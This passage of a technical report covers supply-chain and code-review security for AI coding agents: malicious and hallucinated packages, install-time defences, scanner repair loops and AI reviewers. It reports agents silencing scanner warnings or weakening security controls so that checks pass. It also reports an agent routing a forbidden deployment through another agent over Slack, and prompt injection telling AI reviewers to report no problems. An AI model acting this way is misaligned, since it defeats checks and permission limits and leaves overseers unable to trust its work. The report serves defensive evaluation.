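Audits also raise many alerts about code that a project never runs. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts by hand in 16 repositories and confirmed only 9, a precision of 8%. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned `activesupport`, but the project used only a small part of that large library and none of the vulnerable modules. The sample is small, and the reviewers may have missed unusual ways to reach some of the flaws.

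Reachability analysis tries to filter out such alerts. It searches a call graph, like the one taint analysis uses, for a path from the program's entry points to the vulnerable function. Suppose the Paperpress flaw is in `render_html`, which the invoice service calls directly, and the Inflatekit flaw is in `unpack_archive`. The Paperpress alert stays, but for the Inflatekit alert, the analysis has to determine whether any call path through Paperpress and Glyphbox reaches `unpack_archive`.

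Zhou and colleagues checked whether projects used the vulnerable functions, which cut their 113 alerts to 42 and kept all 9 confirmed ones. They also automated the check for 12 projects written in Go, where it cut 121 alerts to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most other advisories mention them only in ordinary text, if at all, which makes the check hard to automate.

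A call missing from the call graph can hide a real vulnerability, just as it can make taint analysis miss a data flow. If Glyphbox picks its unpacking function from a dictionary at run time and the analyser can't determine what the dictionary holds, the analyser finds no path to `unpack_archive` and wrongly classifies the flaw as unreachable.

In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs to check verdicts that code was unreachable. They built the call graphs with the code analyser Joern. In the terminal recorder asciinema, 123 functions seemed unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, a tool that searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 such functions ran. The main causes of these errors were functions and classes that the program passed around as values, and Python features that run a function without an explicit call.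 Four links missing from asciinema's call graph accounted for 50 of its 113 errors.

The researchers chose these programs because Joern's call graphs disagreed with hand-made ones, so the error rates are probably higher than in typical programs. They also tested the programs' own functions rather than vulnerable library functions, although any path to a library has to pass through the program's own code. They cite a study of JavaScript packages in which reachability analysis missed about 48% of the cases that people had identified.

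Replacing doubtful verdicts with "unknown" removed the mistaken "unreachable" label from 62 of the 113 functions in asciinema, but from none of the five mislabeled security findings.

Reachability is therefore more useful for deciding which alerts to fix first than for dismissing them. If a compatible patched version exists, installing it may take less work than proving that the old one is harmless.

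Teams that dismiss an alert can record the reason in a standard format, VEX, but scanners may apply the record incorrectly. Rasheed and colleagues wrote a VEX statement that a certain library's use of Log4j was safe, then scanned four applications containing that library. Three of them also used Log4j directly, so only the fourth application's alert should have been removed. Trivy removed the alert for all four, while Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept it for all four. A correct exception can also become outdated if an agent's later commit calls the vulnerable function.

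## Why audits miss invented and malicious packages

A dependency audit can only match packages against existing advisories. The flaw in Paperpress was an honest mistake in a useful library, and somebody eventually wrote an advisory about it. But an attacker may need a malicious package to go unnoticed for only a few hours, and an audit run during that time will pass the package because no advisory exists yet.

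Suppose the agent had tried to install `flask-paperpress`, a name it made up by joining Paperpress to Flask. (This name is fictional too.) If the registry, the server that package managers download from, has no package by that name, the installation fails and does no harm. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, the audit finds no advisory for the package, and the check passes.

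### Installing a package can run its code

Pre-commit hooks and CI scans start with a commit, but an agent often installs a new package before that so that it can run the tests. An npm package can include a `preinstall` script that runs automatically on installation. Python's installer, pip, can also run a package's code when it builds the package from source. This code has the agent's permissions, and *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that installing a malicious package may expose the agent's data and the systems further down the pipeline. The package may therefore send a secret, such as a payment key, to an attacker before a pre-commit hook scans for it.

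The malware check in a Copilot session has the same limitation, because it may run after the agent has installed the package.

CI can run the malicious code a second time. If a job installs the project's packages before auditing them, any install scripts have already run by the time the audit starts, possibly with access to the team's deployment credentials. Auditing the lock file before installing is safer. With npm, `npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts` creates a lock file without running any scripts. This order protects the CI server but not the machine the agent worked on.

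### The keyv attack of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, an attacker used a JavaScript maintainer's GitHub account to publish a malicious version of keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. The malware, which security researchers call ChainDrop, was a worm that used the publishing credentials it stole to infect other packages. The times below are in UTC and come from Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) and OSV's advisory, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026).

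| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds the malware to keyv's source code |
| 09:35 | The project's own release process publishes keyv 6.0.0 |
| 09:38 | The worm publishes its first infected package from another maintainer |
| 09:49 | A GitHub issue reports the attack |
| 10:39 | npm removes the first of the maintainer's 11 malicious releases |
| 11:16 | Eight of the 11 are still the default version of their package |
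| 11:19 | The advisory for keyv 6.0.0 appears |
| 13:20 | The worm has reached 444 packages and 2,212 versions |

The advisory came 1 hour and 44 minutes after the release, and some audits may not have detected the problem until later. OSV lists import times of 21:33 that evening and 00:10 the next day for the two reports behind its record. Snyk published its own advisory that day but doesn't give the time.

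A project whose lock file named an older version was safe until somebody updated the dependency. But an agent that ran `npm install keyv` that morning would have installed the malicious version, because npm chooses the release tagged as the latest when the command doesn't specify one. The agent's tests would probably have passed, since the attacker had left the library's own code unchanged.

The `preinstall` script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to start the worm. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) explains that, outside CI, the worm detached itself from the installation so it could keep collecting credentials after npm had finished. Deleting the package afterwards would not have stopped the worm.

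The attacker also added files to keyv's repository that can run the malware without a package being installed. They run it when someone starts a Claude Code session in the repository or opens the folder in VS Code (which may ask for permission first).

The package would also have passed a check of its origin. npm supports provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a release. The attacker had changed the source and let the real build process run, so the record for keyv 6.0.0 was genuine. Datadog Security Labs points out that provenance doesn't show whether a release is safe.

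The delay was similar when an attacker took over axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, in March 2026. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, the first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. A security company filed an advisory at 01:50, and npm removed the malicious versions at about 03:15. After the malware ran, it replaced its own files with a harmless copy. A later audit of the affected computer would therefore also have missed the attack, according to an article from the United Nations University.

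Even a much faster advisory process would have trouble keeping up with a worm. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that in May 2026, one worm used the release process of the JavaScript project TanStack to publish 84 malicious releases in about six minutes.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

The keyv and axios attackers needed control of a maintainer's account. An attacker without that access can register a package name that language models tend to invent, which is called slopsquatting. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the names of any suggested packages that don't exist. The attacker then registers malicious packages under some of those names and waits for a model to suggest one to somebody else.

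Registering an invented package name is free, and neither npm nor PyPI, the public registry for Python, reviews a new user's first upload. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that collecting such names on the scale of its study costs about $1,160 in model fees.

An invented name can also spread without an attacker. `react-codeshift` combines the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. According to the security company Aikido, it first appeared in a single commit of 47 AI-written agent skills. People copied the skills, and eventually 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to run the package. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could. His package was empty, but agents were soon trying to install it.

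### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the standard measurement of how often models invent packages. It used 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

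Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In his first results, published in May, 4.62–6.10% of package mentions were of invented packages, depending on the model. In November he checked every name against the live registries and removed correct code that he had counted as wrong. That lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, to 3.63–5.02%.

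| Model | Python mentions invented | JavaScript mentions invented | All mentions invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

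GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because 31.5% of its answers contained no usable code. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate per mention but still invented 605 different names.

All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with public weights, no longer stands out from the commercial models. But the commercial models have hardly improved since 2024, when the best of them invented 3.59% of its packages. The real improvement may be even smaller, because the 2024 figures probably include some of the errors that Churilov removed from his own.

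The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders cannot register some of the 104 because the registries reserve or prohibit them.

People registered only 25 of the study's 2,282 different invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. If models suggest the registered names as often as the rest, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

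How often models invent packages depends heavily on the questions they are given. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), six models invented almost no packages when given 189 ordinary programming tasks built around well-known libraries. In Churilov's study, questions from Stack Overflow led to fewer invented names than questions written by a language model.

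Neither study tested agents. An agent that looks up a package before installing it could avoid many of these errors. But an agent that tries similar names after a failed installation may make things worse, because the first name that installs could belong to an attacker.

### Why a registry lookup isn't enough

The simplest test for an invented package is to look up its name in the registry, which returns a 404 if no such package exists. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes this test.

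*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) added a second test for packages that do exist. A classifier examined each package's name and metadata, such as the number of maintainers and whether the page links to GitHub. Raj and Sahu tried this on Python code that two Llama models, which people can run on their own computers, wrote in response to 300 prompts. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes.

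The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Half of the flagged names existed, so a registry lookup alone would have passed them.

Raj and Sahu call the existing packages squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they didn't check each one. Many of the flags may be false alarms. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90. Python programs load the image library Pillow by writing `import PIL`, and the detector took names from import statements, so it may have flagged correct code. Similarly, `skimage` is the correct import name for scikit-image.

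The detector had a list of import names that differ from package names, including `pil`, but used it only after a 404 response. Otherwise, an attacker could have registered a name on the list and passed the package off as the real library. So when a package called `pil` existed, the detector assessed that package, even if the program used Pillow.

The classifier also tends to flag new and small projects. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provided 82% of its signal. A simple rule that flagged only packages with no maintainers and no GitHub link worked about as well. But the PyPI interface that the detector queried usually doesn't report maintainers, so a legitimate project can appear to have none. An attacker can also easily add a GitHub link.

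Hillah and colleagues had a similar problem with a test that flags recently registered packages that list no author or very little other information. On 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, it raised ten flags that a registry lookup would not have. All ten were for two real packages, and the researchers did not judge either one malicious.

The researchers suggest giving each flag a probability instead of a yes or no. A package that doesn't exist scores about 0.98, and a new package with no named author scores 0.30. A team could then block anything above 0.90 and send anything else above 0.20 to a reviewer. The researchers estimated the 0.30 rather than measuring it, so a team would have to adjust it as reviewers confirm or reject the flags.

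### Defences that act before or during installation

A team can restrict what the agent installs without first proving that a package is malicious. The table shows how five common defences would handle three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Invented name that an attacker registered | keyv 6.0.0 in its first two hours | Malicious package that is years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of package names | Blocks it | Allows it if keyv is on the list | Blocks it unless somebody approved it |
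| Minimum age of seven days | Blocks it for a week | Blocks it | Allows it |
| No install scripts | Stops only code that runs during installation | Stops the `preinstall` script | Stops only code that runs during installation |
| Pinned versions and hashes | No effect on a newly added package | Keeps existing projects on the old version | No effect on a newly added package |
| Registry proxy with a malware list | Blocks it once it is on the list | Blocks it once it is on the list | Blocks it once it is on the list |

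An allowlist is the strongest defence against invented names, because the agent can install only packages that a person has approved. But someone has to review every new package and its dependencies while the agent waits, and a busy reviewer may approve a plausible name like `flask-paperpress` without looking closely. Listing only names also leaves a team exposed if an attacker takes over an approved package. To guard against that, the team has to approve individual versions, which adds work with every update.

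A minimum age for package releases, often called a cooldown, takes little effort to adopt and would have worked well against the malicious keyv and axios releases, which npm removed within hours. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how Dependabot and several package managers, including npm and uv, added the setting in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious updates. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to exempt urgent ones.

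Attackers can also wait before adding malware to a package. Trend Micro reports that about 18 hours before the axios attack, the attacker published a clean version of the package that would later carry the malware, to avoid alarms about brand-new packages. A seven-day rule would have blocked the malicious version, but it can't stop malware that goes unnoticed for more than a week. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Advisories didn't cover all of them, according to *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), so an audit could have missed some.

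Disabling install scripts, for example with `npm ci --ignore-scripts`, would have stopped keyv's malware from running during installation. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, often to compile code, so Snyk recommends a short list of exceptions. The setting does not stop malware in the library itself, which runs when the agent tests the code it has written. Antipov (2026) reported in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that a worm that spread through npm and PyPI in September 2026 ran only when a program used the infected package.

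Pinning protects packages that a project already uses. The lock file records each package's exact version and a hash of its contents, and the package manager refuses a file that doesn't match. The team has to make updates deliberately, so a malicious new release can't enter the project by itself. But if the agent adds a package that is already malicious, the lock file records the malicious file's hash, and the package manager accepts that file in every later installation.

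A registry proxy sits between the package manager and the public registry and can refuse a download, so it is one of the few checks that can act while the agent is still working. A team can use it to block known malware and to enforce an allowlist or a minimum package age for every developer and agent at once. Datadog offers a free tool that blocks known malware on a developer's machine, but Datadog gives no figures for how many attacks the tool stops.

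A malware list's effectiveness depends on how quickly somebody detects the attack. In the axios case, the security company Socket detected the malicious dependency within about six minutes, 16 minutes before the first malicious version of axios appeared. A proxy that received this result immediately could have protected its users from the start. But automatic scanners also miss attacks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a worm already known to researchers got past npm's malware scanning in four releases in September 2026.

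Hastily compiled lists can also block safe packages. On the day of the keyv attack, OSV's *MAL-2026-12020* (2026) classified `@keyv/redis` 6.0.0 as malicious, although Amazon's scanner had found nothing harmful in it. Snyk also found that the `@keyv/` packages were clean.

A proxy may store copies of packages and keep serving a malicious release after npm has removed it, so the team has to delete those copies as well. If the agent's machine has another route to the public registry, the agent can bypass the proxy by changing one setting.

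For the invoice service, a reasonable start would be a proxy with a seven-day minimum age and human approval for any package new to the project. The team should also keep the live payment key and other valuable credentials out of the environment where the agent installs packages, so that a malicious package that gets through has less to steal.

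## What happens when agents and AI reviewers act on the findings

Coding agents increasingly act on what checks report. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, when CI fails or a reviewer leaves comments, an agent often makes the first round of changes before the author returns to the pull request.

In this repair loop, a scanner checks the code, and a script passes each finding to the agent, usually with the file, the line and the rule's message. The agent edits the code, and the scanner checks it again. The loop stops when the scanner reports nothing or after a set number of rounds.

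### Which flaws survive the loop

Suppose a change contains 10 flaws, the scanner's rules can detect 4 of them, and the agent repairs all 4 correctly.

| | Flaws in the code | Flaws the scanner reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Scan after the repairs | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The code is safer than before, but the scanner can't detect any of the flaws that are left, because the loop has already removed the ones its rules can find. The final clean result doesn't show how many remain, since the loop would have ended the same way with none or with 60.

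By Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, 39% of GPT-4o's code samples were vulnerable. If an agent had correctly repaired every vulnerable sample that CodeQL flagged, that share would have fallen to about 26%, but it would have stayed at 39% if the agent had only made the warnings disappear. CodeQL would have passed every sample in both cases.

### Judging repairs without the scanner

The scanner that guided the repairs can't also judge them, so in their November 2026 study Lunghi and colleagues used independent security tests to compare these methods:

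- **FDSP** is a full repair loop. The model puts Bandit's report into words, proposes several fixes and refines the code until Bandit reports nothing.
- **PromSec** uses Bandit only to score each version. A neural network alters a graph of the code, and a language model rewrites the code to match.
- **Self-Refine** uses no scanner. The model criticises its own code and rewrites it.
- **Comment** and **Steering**, the study's own methods, run Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep raises an alert, they delete the flagged code and add the warning to a code comment or to the prompt before the model continues.

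The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models tested. A language model judged security on RiskyPy, while BaxBench tested it with live exploits.

| Method | RiskyPy: working, no alerts | RiskyPy: working and secure | BaxBench: working and secure | Output tokens on RiskyPy, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.0% | 52.5% | 38.9% | 1 |
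| Self-Refine | 26.5% | 63.5% | 37.7% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 53.9% | 66.2% | 2.4% | 9.8 |
| PromSec | 8.2% | 44.7% | 38.1% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 22.4% | 45.7% | 38.9% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 57.1% | 64.4% | 28.6% | 1.7 |

On RiskyPy, where the tasks suit the scanners, FDSP and Steering produced clear gains. But Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so asking the model to recheck its code may account for much of the improvement.

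On BaxBench, no method beat the unguided model. FDSP changed the network address on which the servers listened, so neither users nor attackers could connect, and almost none of its applications worked. No exploits succeeded for that reason, so FDSP would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

Scanner guidance looked much more effective when the scanners themselves were used to measure the results. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four scanner-guided methods (Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP) against no guidance on each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek.

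The RiskyPy judge is imperfect. It matched two human experts on about 85% of the programs they agreed on, but they agreed on only 33 of 50. The models wrote single files and couldn't run them, so a full coding agent that tests its repairs might do better.

### Repairing the flaw or silencing the warning

Suppose Bandit reports the query in the invoice service's search function. At least three edits would make the warning go away:

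| Agent's edit | Bandit's next report | SQL injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use a parameterised query | Nothing | Fails |
| Build the same string with `"".join([...])` | Nothing | Succeeds |
| Add the comment `# nosec`, which tells Bandit to ignore the line | Nothing | Succeeds |

Lunghi and colleagues recorded what happened after each alert during Steering. With DeepSeek, in 92 cases an insecure program stopped triggering an alert and still worked. The program was now secure in 64 of those cases and still insecure in 28. With the older model Qwen2.5-72B, 15 were secure and 20 were not. The researchers label the insecure cases "Silenced", but in some of them the model had fixed the reported flaw and a different one remained, so the share of repairs that only silenced a warning is lower than 28 of 92 for DeepSeek and 20 of 35 for Qwen.

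The outcome depended on how much code the repair affected. One rule flags unsafe XML parsers. Switching to a safer parser usually means changing a single line, and following the rule did more good than harm for two of the three models. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

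Nobody seems to have counted how often agents add suppression comments in ordinary pull requests. The closest evidence is Deng and colleagues' study of deployed applications, in which agents caused 100 flaws by weakening security controls to get rid of errors. People also misuse suppressions. Xiong and Zhang cite a finding that 50.8% of suppressions no longer hide any warning because the code has changed, though they could hide a real warning later.

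A team can have CI require a person's approval for any pull request that adds a suppression comment or changes the scanner's settings. That would catch the `# nosec` edit but not the `join` edit. A test that sends the attack text to the search page would catch both. OpenAI's security agent, Codex Security, tries to write such a test for each repair. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, the test should fail before the repair and pass afterwards, and if the agent can't write a reliable one, it records that the proof is incomplete.

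### False alarms when an agent reads them

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, so they leave sound code alone but may miss a real flaw. An agent is more likely to respond to a false alarm by changing sound code.

Acting on a finding can break an application. In BaxBench, for example, Semgrep flags the network setting that makes the server reachable. In Steering, the models were prompted to follow the scanner's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. If an agent removed that setting from the invoice service, tests inside the same container could still pass, and the team might learn of the problem only after deployment.

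The models sometimes rejected a warning. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a URL supplied by the user, and DeepSeek kept that feature in 53% of the cases where Semgrep flagged it. Between 39% and 52% of the working RiskyPy programs that the scanners flagged were secure, so an agent that acts on every alert will make many unnecessary edits.

Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest letting the model contest a finding, as long as it explains why the specification requires the flagged behaviour.

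### Using language models to filter false alarms

A language model can also check each alert before anyone acts on it. In a comparison first released in January 2026, Xiong and Zhang tested three agent frameworks with three models on scanner alerts about the Java test programs in the OWASP Benchmark. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of safe programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%.

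They then gave the same agent the vulnerable programs. It wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%, and the rate varied greatly by type:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing "secure" setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
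| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The agent was reliable when it could follow data through the code. With weak cryptography and similar flaws, it sometimes treated a real problem as only a departure from best practice, or assumed a protection that wasn't there.

A filter can only lower the recall of the scanner before it:

recall after filtering = scanner's recall × share of real flaws that the filter keeps

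If a filter kept 78% of the flaws that Semgrep found in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, recall would fall from 54% to about 42%.

On a small sample of CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, results depended heavily on the model and framework. GPT-5 with OpenHands recognised 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands dismissed no real flaws but recognised only 12 of 31 false alarms. One person labelled most of these alerts, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

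The best result came from 50 alerts in recent C and C++ projects, where SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real problems. The same model recognised only 8 of the false alarms when it received all the relevant files at once and had to answer immediately, so the advantage came from investigating step by step and not just from having more code to read. On the OWASP Benchmark, this agent cost about $0.15 per case, while the cheapest combination cost less than a cent.

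*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested a more cautious filter on the same benchmark. The filter cut Semgrep's false alarms from 560 to 64 and lowered recall by only 3.1%. Its score on weak cryptography was nearly perfect, perhaps because its prompts included guidance for each type of weakness. It also keeps an alert if the model fails, times out or returns an unreadable answer, so a technical fault can't hide a flaw. But the benchmark covers only 11 types of weakness, and guidance written for those may not work as well on ordinary code.

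Xiong and Zhang advise against letting such a filter dismiss alerts automatically. A team can use it to decide which alerts people should read first, and have a person confirm any dismissal that involves cryptography or configuration.

### Claude Security and Codex Security

A filter can't find flaws that the scanner missed. AI reviewers such as GitHub's AI Scan look for flaws by reading the code itself, and the companies that make the leading coding agents now sell reviewers too.

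Anthropic's Claude Security starts by reading a project's code and writing a threat model, which describes how attackers might reach the system and what they could damage. The team can correct the threat model and add facts that aren't in the code, such as who can reach a service or which risks the company accepts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, it then scans new commits as they arrive and re-examines each finding before reporting it. Its findings can include missing ownership checks, such as when a request for order 123 returns someone else's order. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude Security now also works inside pull requests.

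OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026. It tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and writes exploits to confirm them, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). OpenAI has since added a version for pull requests and a command-line tool that teams can run in CI.

| | Claude Security | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Up to eight repositories per project, and the threat model | In a pull request, the diff and related code; in other modes, a whole repository |
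| Effect on a merge | Recommends repairs in the pull request | Comments on the pull request; in CI, can fail a check above a chosen severity |
| Repairs | Proposes patches for a person to approve | Proposes patches for a person to approve |
| Availability | Public beta for Enterprise customers | Pull request reviews are in research preview for several paid plans |
| Price | The cost of the tokens used | Not listed in OpenAI's guide |

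*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement used by Anthropic's engineers. Before the pull request opens, a second agent with no memory of the first agent's session reviews each change. Two more AI reviews follow, one for bugs and one for security, and an unresolved finding from either blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people.

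### What AI reviewers add

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can look for flaws that general rules can't express. A reviewer can infer the invoice service's policy from the code or read it in the threat model. In the FLINT comparison, Claude Code recognised most of the functions with broken authorisation, though the researchers had told it where to look.

The companies report encouraging results. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, estimates that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Wang reports that the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. But teams undo changes that cause visible trouble, and a security flaw may cause none.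 An invoice page with no ownership check, for example, works normally for honest customers, so nobody would have a reason to undo it.

Neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's guide gives a recall or false alarm rate for its product, and this report includes no independent test of either one. Results for general coding agents may not apply to them, because the security products use different models, prompts and verification steps.

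Checking the findings can also take more time than people have. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

### Different answers on different runs

Anthropic describes Claude Security's scans as "stochastic by design", meaning that two scans of the same code can give different results. This makes it risky to treat a single clean run as a pass. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting a certain flaw on each independent run. If an agent submits the same code three times, the chance that at least one run misses the flaw is

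1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Combining findings from several runs of the reviewer helps catch flaws that it reports only some of the time, but not flaws that it always misses. ABSENTIA's repeated runs suggest that both kinds exist, because half of the flaws were found in all five runs. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average, so if every flaw had been equally likely to be found, only about 15% would have been found all five times.

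A gate should therefore keep a finding open until somebody repairs the flaw or rejects the finding, even if the next run doesn't repeat it. Claude Security tracks findings between scans, but a dismissed finding doesn't reappear, so a single wrong dismissal can hide a flaw indefinitely. Claude Code can also mark findings as resolved if a user connects it to Claude Security and asks it to. A team that wants an independent check should not let the agent that wrote the code do this.

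The opposite problem is a loop that takes very long to finish. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. It also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### When the author and the reviewer share a model

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same flaw twice. Suppose an agent forgets the ownership check on 10 pages. A reviewer that misses 20% of such flaws would let 2 through, but one that tends to make the same mistakes as the author might miss 60% and let 6 through. These numbers are made up, and there is little evidence about how much the author's and reviewer's mistakes really overlap.

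Clinton argues that several reviewers with narrow tasks don't share biases and blind spots, but gives no measurements to support this. Narrow tasks probably do help. GPT-4o, for example, fixed its faulty redirect check once Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned open redirects. But this works only if somebody asks the right question. Anthropic runs static analysers alongside its AI reviewers, and OpenAI recommends keeping existing scanners. Static analysers have blind spots too, but these don't come from the model that wrote the code.

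AI reviewers can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the material under review contains instructions that the model may follow, such as a comment telling it to report no problems. The documentation for an earlier Anthropic tool, *Claude Code Security Review*, warns that the tool isn't hardened against these attacks and should review only trusted pull requests. An agent's pull request may not be trustworthy, because the agent could have copied text from a website or a package.

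These risks matter more as AI systems also take over approval. In November 2026, Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, which reviews and repairs pull requests and can approve them under policies the team sets (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

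Separating agents' permissions limits the damage one agent can do, but only if the limits also cover indirect routes, such as requests to other agents. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that was allowed to investigate incidents but not to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push the fix. A human review stopped the change.

A team can test its own AI reviewer before relying on it. Anthropic first runs new AI reviewers in a trial mode, in which people approve their comments, and tries to get malicious changes past them. The invoice team could similarly create test pull requests, some with missing ownership checks and some correct, and run the reviewer several times on each. Some of the flaws should come from the team's own coding agent, because a reviewer built on the same model may be most likely to miss them.
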